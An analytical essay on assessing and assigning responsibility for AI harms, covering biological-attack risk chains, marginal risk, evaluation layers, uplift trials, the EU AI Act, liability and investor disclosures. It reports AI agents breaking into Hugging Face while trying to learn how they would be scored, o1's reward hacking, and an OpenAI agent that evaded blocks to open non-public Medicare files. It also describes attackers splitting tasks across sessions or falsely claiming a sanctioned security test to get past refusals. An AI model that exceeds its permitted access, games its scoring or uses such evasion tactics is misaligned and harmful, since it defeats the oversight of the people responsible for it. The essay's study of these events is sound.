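Help with planning would look impressive in a test because it raises that step's chance of success from one half to nearly 1, but it adds much less risk than help with spreading. No probability can exceed 1, so help with a step that already succeeds half the time can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds, while help with a step that succeeds one time in twenty can multiply that chance by up to 20. Evaluators should therefore look first at the steps where attackers usually fail.

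The second row also assumes that people who need a model's help with planning will do as well in the laboratory as people who don't, but they may do worse. Suppose that out of 100 people who make an attempt, 50 can plan unaided and another 40 can with the model's help. If those 40 have a 2% chance of producing the pathogen instead of 10%, the overall success rate rises to only 0.29%. But easier planning could also tempt more people to try, and twice as many attempts at the same odds would double the risk.

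Severity depends partly on the country under attack. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a society's vulnerability (such as the state of its hospitals), its capacity to cope with a shock (such as emergency plans and stocks of medicine) and its longer-term capacity to adapt. Some precautions of this kind would change particular terms in the chain. For instance, screening synthetic DNA orders makes production harder, while stocks of medicine reduce deaths.

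They tried the framework on Australia with public data and found that stockpiles and screening could be improved. But they had no standard for how much resilience is enough, and did not attempt an overall score. Nobody can yet multiply indicators like these by a model's test results to calculate expected deaths, but the indicators do show why the same model could pose different risks in two countries.

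### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is how much an AI system adds to the risk that exists without it. In the table, it is 0.2 percentage points for help with planning and 2.25 points for help with spreading. A test that only checks whether a chatbot will answer a dangerous question cannot measure marginal risk, because an attacker might find the same answer in a library.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply the idea to whether developers should publish their models' weights. They compare the risk of publishing with the risk from existing models and other technology, and allow for existing defences. They considered the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for sexual images of people who have not consented. Their judgement about software flaws needs revisiting after the break-in at Hugging Face.

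The result depends heavily on the baseline. If each new model raises an attacker's chances of success by a fifth over the previous model, each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the chances are about six times what they were. A developer who compares a new model only with those already on the market will miss the cumulative increase, so an assessment should also include a baseline without AI.

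### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures the reader to a harmful web page or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. Because the fraudster does not have to reveal what is behind the link, the model cannot distinguish this request from a marketing department's, and it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

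Their second example is biological weapons. They argued that the information is already online, that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the product, and that most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary bioengineering. Their third example is disinformation. They cited research that found that true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy on social media. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries and add the misleading context himself.

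They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review accounts afterwards. An analyst who sees hundreds of queries from one account, and perhaps the finished attack, has much more evidence than a model judging a single request.

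Narayanan and Kapoor allow several exceptions. Some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and they want models to refuse requests for it. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They also think it makes sense to study models when the worry is that people will rely on bad legal or medical advice. They say their argument also applies to bias, accidents and some other failures, but less strongly.

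They first listed sexual images of non-consenting adults as an exception too, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person has consented. They still think a model should refuse all requests for nude images, because they consider the loss to legitimate users acceptable. If refusing can be worthwhile even when the model lacks context, the lack of context does not by itself show that defences belong elsewhere. The decision also depends on how the harm a refusal prevents compares with the legitimate work it blocks. If one request in 1,000 for a persuasive email comes from a fraudster, refusing them all blocks 999 honest users to hinder one crime. If half of the people who ask how to make a particular virus more contagious meant harm, few would object to a model refusing all such requests.

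Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. He argues that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His claim is about where to intervene, while the central claim of the essay he was answering is about what one has to know before calling something safe. The two claims can both be right, just as better brakes can be worth fitting even though a car's safety also depends on the road and the driver.

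The choice also depends on how people get the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters and monitoring. Once a developer has published the weights, users can remove the filters. The developer's only remaining safeguard is then any safety training it gave the model, which users can often undo with further training.

Several safeguards are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If the same rewording gets past every filter, adding more filters achieves little. Engineers call this a common mode failure, and McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest using the concept to assess the safeguards around AI models. The risk of such failures is a further reason to put some defences in the model and others far from it, since a trick that works on a language model will not necessarily get a harmful link past an email scanner.

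### Agents that see more of the context

The premise that a model lacks context was strongest for a chatbot that saw only what its user typed. An agent collects information as it works. If a criminal uses one to steal passwords, it may read the victim's public profiles, write the phishing email, build the page it links to and log in to the account. By then it has most of the information that a chatbot asked only to write the email would lack. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say developers should watch for automated chains of this kind.

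Attackers can adapt by asking for the email in one session and the web page in another, so that neither request looks suspicious, or by telling the agent that the victim's employer has ordered a security test. The agent might find the employer's website, but it can seldom verify a contract for the test, so the premise still largely holds against a careful attacker.

However, splitting up a job takes the skill and time that an unskilled attacker hoped to save by using an agent. If a model refuses the whole job but helps with innocent-looking parts, the attacker still has to split it up. If only one attacker in five can do this well enough and the rest give up, the refusal removes four fifths of this risk, even if the model detects none of the parts as malicious.

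The premise matters least when the agent itself departs from its instructions. No user hid a purpose from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor restricted their claims mainly to misuse, so the incident does not refute them, but their title is broader than their argument. Testing a model in many different settings can show something about how it behaves when it is stuck. If it breaks rules in most of them, it is reasonable to attribute the tendency to the model.

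### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort evaluations into three layers, each covering more context than the last. Capability evaluation examines the AI system and its technical parts. Human-interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the system. Systemic-impact evaluation examines the system's effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

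They illustrate the layers with misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system states falsehoods. Whether readers believe them depends on who the readers are and whether the application labels its output, so measuring this requires a study with people. Any effect on public knowledge also depends on whether a country has fact-checkers and trusted sources. The layers need not occur in order, and a wider layer can affect a narrower one. For example, the opinions of people who label training data can influence what a system can do.

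Each layer describes a larger whole than the one before, so the layers are levels of composition in the sense introduced earlier. The tests of hiring models on pairs of résumés belong to the first layer, the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots to the second, and the payroll study of young workers to the third.

Most safety evaluations of generative AI examine capability. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that, of the evaluations their team knew of by 10 October 2023, 85.6% examined capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. A later review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), searched academic databases and company documents up to 15 December 2023 and collected more than 200 evaluations, most of which again examined a model's output in isolation.

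These counts are old, and they don't measure how much effort the evaluations took or how useful they were. A team can run a capability test in an afternoon, while a study of employment may take years, so some imbalance would exist even if researchers put equal work into each layer. The imbalance matters because a company that wants evidence about its new model will find many tests of the model's outputs and few of their effects. Weidinger and Isaac think model developers are well placed to test capabilities, while application makers and public authorities are better placed to study users.

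McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, similarly distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns what a general-purpose model can do whatever its use, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a product in its setting. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail residents, whereas in a factory the main precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. An electric motor has far fewer possible uses than a language model, but they report from experience that even a motor is hard to assess apart from its use, because a car may have one on each wheel or a single one on the rear axle, and engineers have to analyse every arrangement.

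The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines both approaches in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. McDermid and colleagues see the same pattern in AI developers' safety frameworks. The pattern starts with model testing, which includes benchmarks that imitate real tasks. In red teaming, experts attack the system to find its weaknesses. Field testing puts the system in conditions similar to real use, usually under some control, and long-term assessments track its impact.

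Testers of a hospital's triage tool could first run the model on a benchmark of old cases and then try to mislead it with strangely worded notes. In a field test, nurses would use the tool on realistic patients, which could reveal whether it makes them less careful. Only a longer study would show whether they lose the skill to manage without it. Each kind of test can reveal problems the others would miss, but a field test costs much more than a benchmark, and its results apply mainly to the hospital that ran it.

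Developers' documents reflect the concentration on capability. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the documents in which developers describe their models. Only 14% had a section on risk, and most of those sections contained only the template's request for information. The researchers used a language model to sort the risks that developers did mention, and compared them with risks from the research literature and incidents reported in the press. The table gives each category's share of mentions or incidents.

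| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Bias and technical failure make up the rest, about 81% of developers' mentions and 51% of incidents, so developers are worried about real problems. But they rarely mention fraud, which depends on what other people do with a model.

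The incident column does not measure true risk, though, because journalists report a scam with a fake video more readily than a slow loss of bargaining power. Rao and colleagues therefore regard researchers' attention to systemic harm as forward-looking. A few much-copied cards probably have a large influence on the developers' column, since its 37,401 mentions of risk include only 2,863 distinct ones.

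### Biology on the screen and in the laboratory

Two trials with similar models tested how much a model's capability in biology improves what its users can do. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult questions and programming tasks to do on a computer, using either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions, and 47 with a technical background each worked in one.

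Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, novices without them 5% and experts without them 22%. These results count against the argument that models add little because the information is already online, since the novices without models had hours to search the internet and still scored only about 5%.

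The exception was a task in which everyone received the scientific paper that contained the key method. Novices with models scored slightly lower on it than those without (53% against 58%). This might mean that models mainly help people find the right source. But the human participants were missing part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result may have other causes.

Models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and many seem to have rejected correct ones. Testing a model alone may therefore overstate what a novice can get from a chatbot. It would be a better guide to what an AI agent could do without a novice.

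*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked there for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

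The tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis chosen after the trial, they pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. If the estimate applied to the production step in the invented chain, it would raise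 the overall chance from 0.25% to about 0.36%, or to 0.66% at the top of the interval.

The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, though it did not complete the core sequence more often. This would fit with models helping more people reach the later steps without making them good at those steps. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, and 69% of the people with models succeeded at that task, compared with 55% of those without. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching.

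Narayanan and Kapoor expected models to add little to what novices can learn online. On this evidence, they were wrong, at least about work done on a screen, and closer to right about laboratory work. But the trials differed in more than their setting, so the contrast in results is only suggestive.

Both trials used models from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. A newer model may make fewer errors in DNA sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues observed, but it may help less with poor manual technique. People also learn to use models better, and tools that automate laboratory work could do the manual work for the novice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it measured only part of the process.

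### Capability tests as early warning

A test may give people time to prepare for a harm even if it cannot show how likely that harm is. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which novices worked on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model gave notable help, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release it under stricter safeguards than earlier models. Trials of this kind had few participants, often eight to ten, and nobody can tell whether the safeguards have prevented an attack.

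The decision can still be reasonable. If safeguards cost $10 million and an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the safeguards are worth buying if they lower the probability of the attack by more than one in 10,000. A developer can judge that a model may have crossed that threshold without a precise estimate. But the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution if someone imagines a large enough disaster, so a developer should also have to say which step in the chain the model makes easier.

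Other warnings concern a model's behaviour. In 2024, OpenAI testers read the written reasoning of a new model, o1, and found new instances of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. McDermid and colleagues took this as initial evidence that reading a model's reasoning is useful for safety tests. Nearly two years later, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. The testers had already identified this tendency in o1, although their tests could not have predicted the date or target of the attack.

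Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk without further safeguards, and tests for early warning signs that a model is approaching one. McDermid and colleagues point out that these capabilities are not hazards in the engineering sense. A model that can acquire computing power for copies of itself might use that power to make pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer. Crossing a threshold is a reason to examine possible uses, but it does not establish how much harm will follow.

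Narayanan and Kapoor also want red teaming to serve as early warning. They think every model can be misused, so they want testers to find out what new things a model would let attackers do, which may mean building the best attack they can. A developer has little reason to do this well, because it would then have to admit that it was releasing a tool for attackers without being able to prevent the misuse. They therefore want outside groups to lead such tests, although outsiders may have interests of their own.

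### Models and uses in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies the risks of models and uses separately. A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk, and faces stricter rules, if it has "high-impact capabilities". Regulators presume that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also put a model in this class based on other criteria, including some that concern the market rather than the network, such as the number of business users.

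The threshold uses the amount of computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Narayanan and Kapoor called a similar American threshold of 10²⁶ operations rather arbitrary. A computation threshold is practical in that a developer can tell before training ends whether a model will cross it, but it becomes less informative as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation.

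The Act's other main class covers high-risk uses, such as filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. A hiring tool can belong to this class even if it runs on a small, old model, although some minor tasks, such as sorting documents, are exempt. A hiring chatbot built on one of the largest models involves both classes, one for the model and one for its use, so different companies may have different duties.

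Having two classes makes sense given the chain. A very capable model may help with steps in many chains, including ones nobody has thought of, so there is a case for testing it before anyone knows how people will use it. With a hiring tool, the harm is close and familiar, and much of the risk depends on the setting. Some risks fall outside both classes. Fraudsters who make fake videos with a small image generator are not using a model with systemic risk or, in most cases, a system on the high-risk list, though the Act has separate disclosure rules for deepfakes.

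The Act probably would not cover income averaging in a scheme like Robodebt either. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but its definition of an AI system is not intended to cover software that only carries out rules people have written.

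## Who is responsible when causes lie at several levels

The AI Act gives different duties to the company that supplies a hiring tool and the employer that uses it. When something goes wrong, each can usually point to something the other did. If a hospital's chatbot wrongly rejects a nurse's job application, the vendor may blame the settings the hospital chose, while the hospital blames the vendor's model.

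### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Suppose a vendor updates its hiring model, and the new version treats part-time work as unemployment. A hospital manager installs the update without testing it, and a recruiter approves the model's rejection of a nurse who has worked part-time for six years. The vendor's engineer, the manager and the recruiter are all causally responsible, because the nurse would have got an interview if any of them had acted differently. Causal responsibility is so easy to acquire that the nurse's last employer has some too, because it offered her only part-time hours.

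A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame or owe the nurse an answer. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for this. The person must have had control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what the action was likely to cause. A recruiter who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so she has little control in practice. The manager didn't know about the fault, but this excuses him only if he had no duty to look for it. Running the update on last year's applications would probably have revealed it.

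Legal responsibility, which a court or regulator can enforce, doesn't always follow blame. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. An employer may deserve blame for refusing to hear any appeal, even if the refusal breaks no law.

### Many hands, gaps and crumple zones

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, who may have known nothing, and blaming the organisation as a whole, which lets every individual escape blame. He wanted to judge each official by their contribution and any excuses they had.

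The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She added three obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and a slow response to complaints contributed.

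The problem of many hands would be smaller if people stopped treating blame as a fixed amount to be shared out. In the earlier example of the two courts, nobody could say what share of the disparity was due to the tool. But blame, unlike damages, doesn't have to add up to 100%. Two people who could each have prevented an overdose, and knew enough to do so, may both be fully to blame for it.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can predict its behaviour, because that behaviour depends on what the machine learns. He concluded that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what it does, and that society must either accept this or stop using such machines.

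The weak step is the one about prediction. A vendor may not know which qualified applicants its model will reject, but if tests show that it wrongly rejects one in 1,000, the vendor can predict about ten such rejections among 10,000 qualified applicants. Most moral and legal standards require people to foresee the kind of harm, not the particular event. People who release an unpredictable machine also have control over whether to release it. A gap in responsibility remains when careful testing could not have revealed even the kind of harm. Strict liability can then compensate the victims, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy.

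In practice, people often blame the wrong person rather than nobody. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The operator shields the technology and its maker from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. After Uber's test car killed the woman with a bicycle in 2018, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but so was Uber, which had relied on her as its backup.

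Elish's point applies to any rule that keeps "a human in the loop". If the hospital responds to the nurse's complaint by requiring the recruiter to sign each rejection, but still gives the recruiter 72 seconds, it changes who gets the blame without reducing mistakes.

### When nobody has done anything wrong

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that have no culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy needs a car to get to work from anywhere she can afford to live. After buying one, she cannot pay the deposit of three months' rent on a new flat, so she and her children may become homeless. The developer, the landlord and the letting agents have all acted lawfully, and some have been kind to her.

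Young calls the vulnerability of people like Sandy structural injustice. She argues that everyone whose actions help to maintain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is a duty to work with others for future change and doesn't imply guilt. How much each person should do depends on their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others.

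The five employers in the earlier example are in a similar position to Sandy's landlord. They rent the same hiring model, so they all reject the same 2,000 qualified people, yet each uses a legal product of ordinary accuracy. On Young's account, they share a duty to find out whom the model excludes and to do something about it, perhaps by agreeing that each will interview some applicants the model rejected. The vendor has more power over the outcome than any of the employers, so it has a greater duty.

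In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that people can too easily ignore a duty if nobody is ever blamed for neglecting it. If the employers learn about the 2,000 applicants and do nothing for five years, they have done something wrong, and it seems odd to say they still bear no guilt. Young's view is most convincing about the period before people know, or could easily find out, what they are contributing to.

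### Whoever could have prevented it at least cost

A well-known answer from law and economics avoids most questions about blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should often fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. The argument has four premises:

1. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.
2. Both kinds of cost can be measured on one scale.
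3. A court or legislature can identify the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply.
4. That party will take precautions if it otherwise has to pay.

The argument works well for defects. Suppose the fault in the vendor's update will cost rejected nurses $1 million in wages across 200 hospitals. The vendor can correct it for $100,000. Each hospital can catch it by rereading every rejected application, at a cost of $20,000, or $4 million for all 200. If the vendor is liable, it will spend $100,000 to avoid paying $1 million. If the hospitals are liable, each faces damages of about $5,000 and will not spend $20,000 to avoid them. They could each pay the vendor $500 for the correction, but every hospital would prefer the others to pay.

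Responsibility is harder to assign when harm comes from many lawful choices. If one of the five employers switched to an equally accurate model with independent errors, the number of people whom all five reject would fall from 2,000 to 400. Any of the five could switch at the same cost, so none is the cheapest avoider, and each has a reason to wait for another to act. The fourth premise fails too, because no applicant can show that a particular employer owes her anything. The same problems arise when a thousand firms each hire one fewer junior employee.

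A deeper problem is that the victim can be the cheapest avoider. Keeping seven years of payslips might cost a welfare recipient less than checking the calculation would cost the state, but few people would hold recipients responsible for Robodebt's false debts. The same reasoning would make a disabled applicant responsible for an unfair rejection, because not applying would have avoided it at very little cost. To rule out such answers, we must first decide what people are entitled to, and we cannot decide that by comparing costs. The second premise also fails for relational harm, since there is no agreed price for losing the right to an answer. The least-cost argument is best kept for deciding who should fix an identifiable defect.

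### Two ways to excuse someone

Both kinds of analysis can provide an excuse. "The algorithm erred" may be a correct technical explanation, but an institution that offers no other leaves out its own decisions to buy the software, act on its output and ignore complaints. The excuse works even when the software has not erred, because few outsiders can check. It also implies that the remedy is a better algorithm, so people may overlook whether those affected can appeal.

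Blaming society can excuse developers. A vendor whose model ranks women lower may say that the model learned this from a sexist world. That often correctly explains where the pattern came from, but the vendor chose the data, could have tested the result, and sold the model anyway. The maker of the health-care algorithm could likewise point to unequal access to doctors, but someone still chose to predict cost.

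In each case, someone treats a true causal explanation as though it settled who is morally responsible. Checking that excuse usually requires evidence from the other kind of analysis, whether social or technical.

| Question | Kind of evidence | In the case of the rejected nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a defect? | Technical | Whether the model scores her lower when only the part-time years change |
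| Could anyone have foreseen the harm? | Mostly technical | Whether a test on old applications would have revealed the fault before release |
| Who could have stopped it? | Social | Whether the recruiter had the time and permission to overrule a rejection |
| Who gained from the risk? | Social | How much the hospital saved on recruiters, and what the vendor charged |

A test result can show that a harm was foreseeable, but it takes emails and meeting minutes to show who received the result and could therefore have foreseen the harm. Who benefited also matters, because it is unfair to keep the savings from a risky practice while other people suffer the harm, even when the practice is lawful.

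### How the law assigns duties

The EU AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, here the vendor, and its deployer, here the employer. For a high-risk use such as hiring, the provider has to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Requiring authority partly addresses Elish's concern, though the Act doesn't specify how much time a recruiter should have for each decision. An employer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

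Applicants also get a right to have the deployer explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. These rules are not yet in force for hiring tools. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

Compensation comes under a different law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product without proof of fault, and a court may take into account the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown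 to be likely. These rules address part of the worry about responsibility gaps, since an injured person doesn't have to explain what happened inside the model. Manufacturers can still usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The Directive compensates death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. A patient injured because a faulty triage tool left her waiting could claim compensation. A nurse who loses a job because of a faulty hiring tool could not claim for lost wages or discrimination alone, and would have to rely on employment and equality law. The European Commission proposed a further directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

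In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether the vendor of hiring software can be liable alongside the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023 after employers using its platform rejected him more than 100 times. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived in the middle of a weekend night, which convinced him that no person had read his application. The timing suggests automation, but an employer's own rule about minimum qualifications could have triggered the email.

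Workday denies the claims and says its tools consider only job qualifications. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* quotes its statement that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If an employer then said it had relied on the software, each would be holding the other responsible. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated to it some of the work of rejecting applicants. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his claim of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever its purpose.

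On 22 June 2026, Lin again refused to dismiss most of the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment law and federal disability law can proceed, including the allegation that gaps in employment serve as a proxy for disability. Only a claim about Asian American applicants failed, on procedural grounds. Several plaintiffs live and applied for jobs outside California, but lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that California law can still apply because the plaintiffs allege that the scoring and rejections originated in Workday's operations there.

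None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Comparing paired applications could show whether a career gap lowers the score. Contracts and settings would show whether Workday or its customers decided that gaps should count, and whether recruiters ever saw the applicants the software had ranked low. If each employer had set its own rule about gaps, Workday's defence would be much stronger.

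### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks in public filings, and can face liability for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines these filings to find out which AI harms companies acknowledge.

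The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model assigned each incident to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and used the same types to classify the filings' passages about AI. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages (kappas of 0.92 and 0.89). For each incident, the researchers checked whether the filings in force when the incident began mentioned its risk type, and whether the next filing did. They could do this for 1,901 incidents.

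For half of these incidents, the company did not disclose the risk type before or after the incident. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures (errors, unreliable performance and security flaws). They covered only 2% of "social system harms", the study's term for disinformation, surveillance, the concentration of power and damage to the supply of reliable information. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in its filings when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But it disclosed no risk of the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%.

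The method favors companies because it counts a vague warning as disclosure. Nearly half of the 94 matches the researchers examined rested on a general sentence such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed." Even the 67% therefore overstates how much investors learn about particular failures. The result for social harms also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks.

| What counts as a match | System failures not disclosed | Social system harms not disclosed |
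|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of 7 broader domains | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 20% | 33% |

Allmendinger and colleagues reasonably defend the finest of these divisions by arguing that a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers doesn't cover the decline of independent news. But the 98% figure applies to specific types of harm, so companies with social harms on their record may still discuss AI in their filings. The gap between the two kinds of harm remains at every level, and chance does not explain it. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, they found that filings would have mentioned 29% of social system harms beforehand, compared with 1% in reality.

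The sample has other limits. It includes only 169 social system harms, and five companies account for 76% of all the matched incidents. The databases depend on press reports. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand for only 8 of its 150 incidents, but a missing disclosure isn't evidence that a company broke the law, since a harm can be serious for the people affected but financially trivial for a very large company.

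The researchers' explanation is that companies disclose a harm in filings when someone can make them pay for it. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can sue, and filings cover somewhat under half of those incidents, but nobody in particular can sue over a weaker press. The study observed disclosures, not what incidents cost companies, so it can't rule out that companies kept quiet about some expensive social harms. But the explanation also fits fraud, for which 42% of incidents went undisclosed. The victims of a deepfake advertisement bear the loss, and American law largely shields the platform that carried it.

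If this is right, liability for defects will not be enough to make AI companies account for harms to the public. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities impose fines, which would turn such harms into financial risks for the companies. They also want companies to disclose how they affect other people, whether or not those effects change profits. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will report serious incidents to authorities but not to the public. But authorities can only fine a company for breaking a rule, so where the harm comes from lawful choices, legislators would first have to change the law.

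### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was looking for information on public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident, partly from documents tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

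OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The agent's persistence, OpenAI's test and a flaw in an old government server all helped cause the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a government media release that refers to "a rogue AI agent". The phrase is fair to the extent that the agent got round controls that had blocked it. But nobody can fine or dismiss an agent, and the phrase makes it easy to forget the two organisations that can be held to account, OpenAI and Services Australia, which runs the portal.

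OpenAI had control, since it chose the task, the safeguards and the access to the internet. Its statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" rebuts a charge of deliberate hacking but not one of carelessness. Under Matthias's argument, the company would not be responsible if nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. The relevant question is whether OpenAI could have foreseen that an agent might look for a forbidden route when refused, even though nobody could have named the portal in advance. About three weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, an internal team had seen agents use the internet in forbidden ways. That is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the risk, though it isn't public whether the people who ran the June test knew about it.

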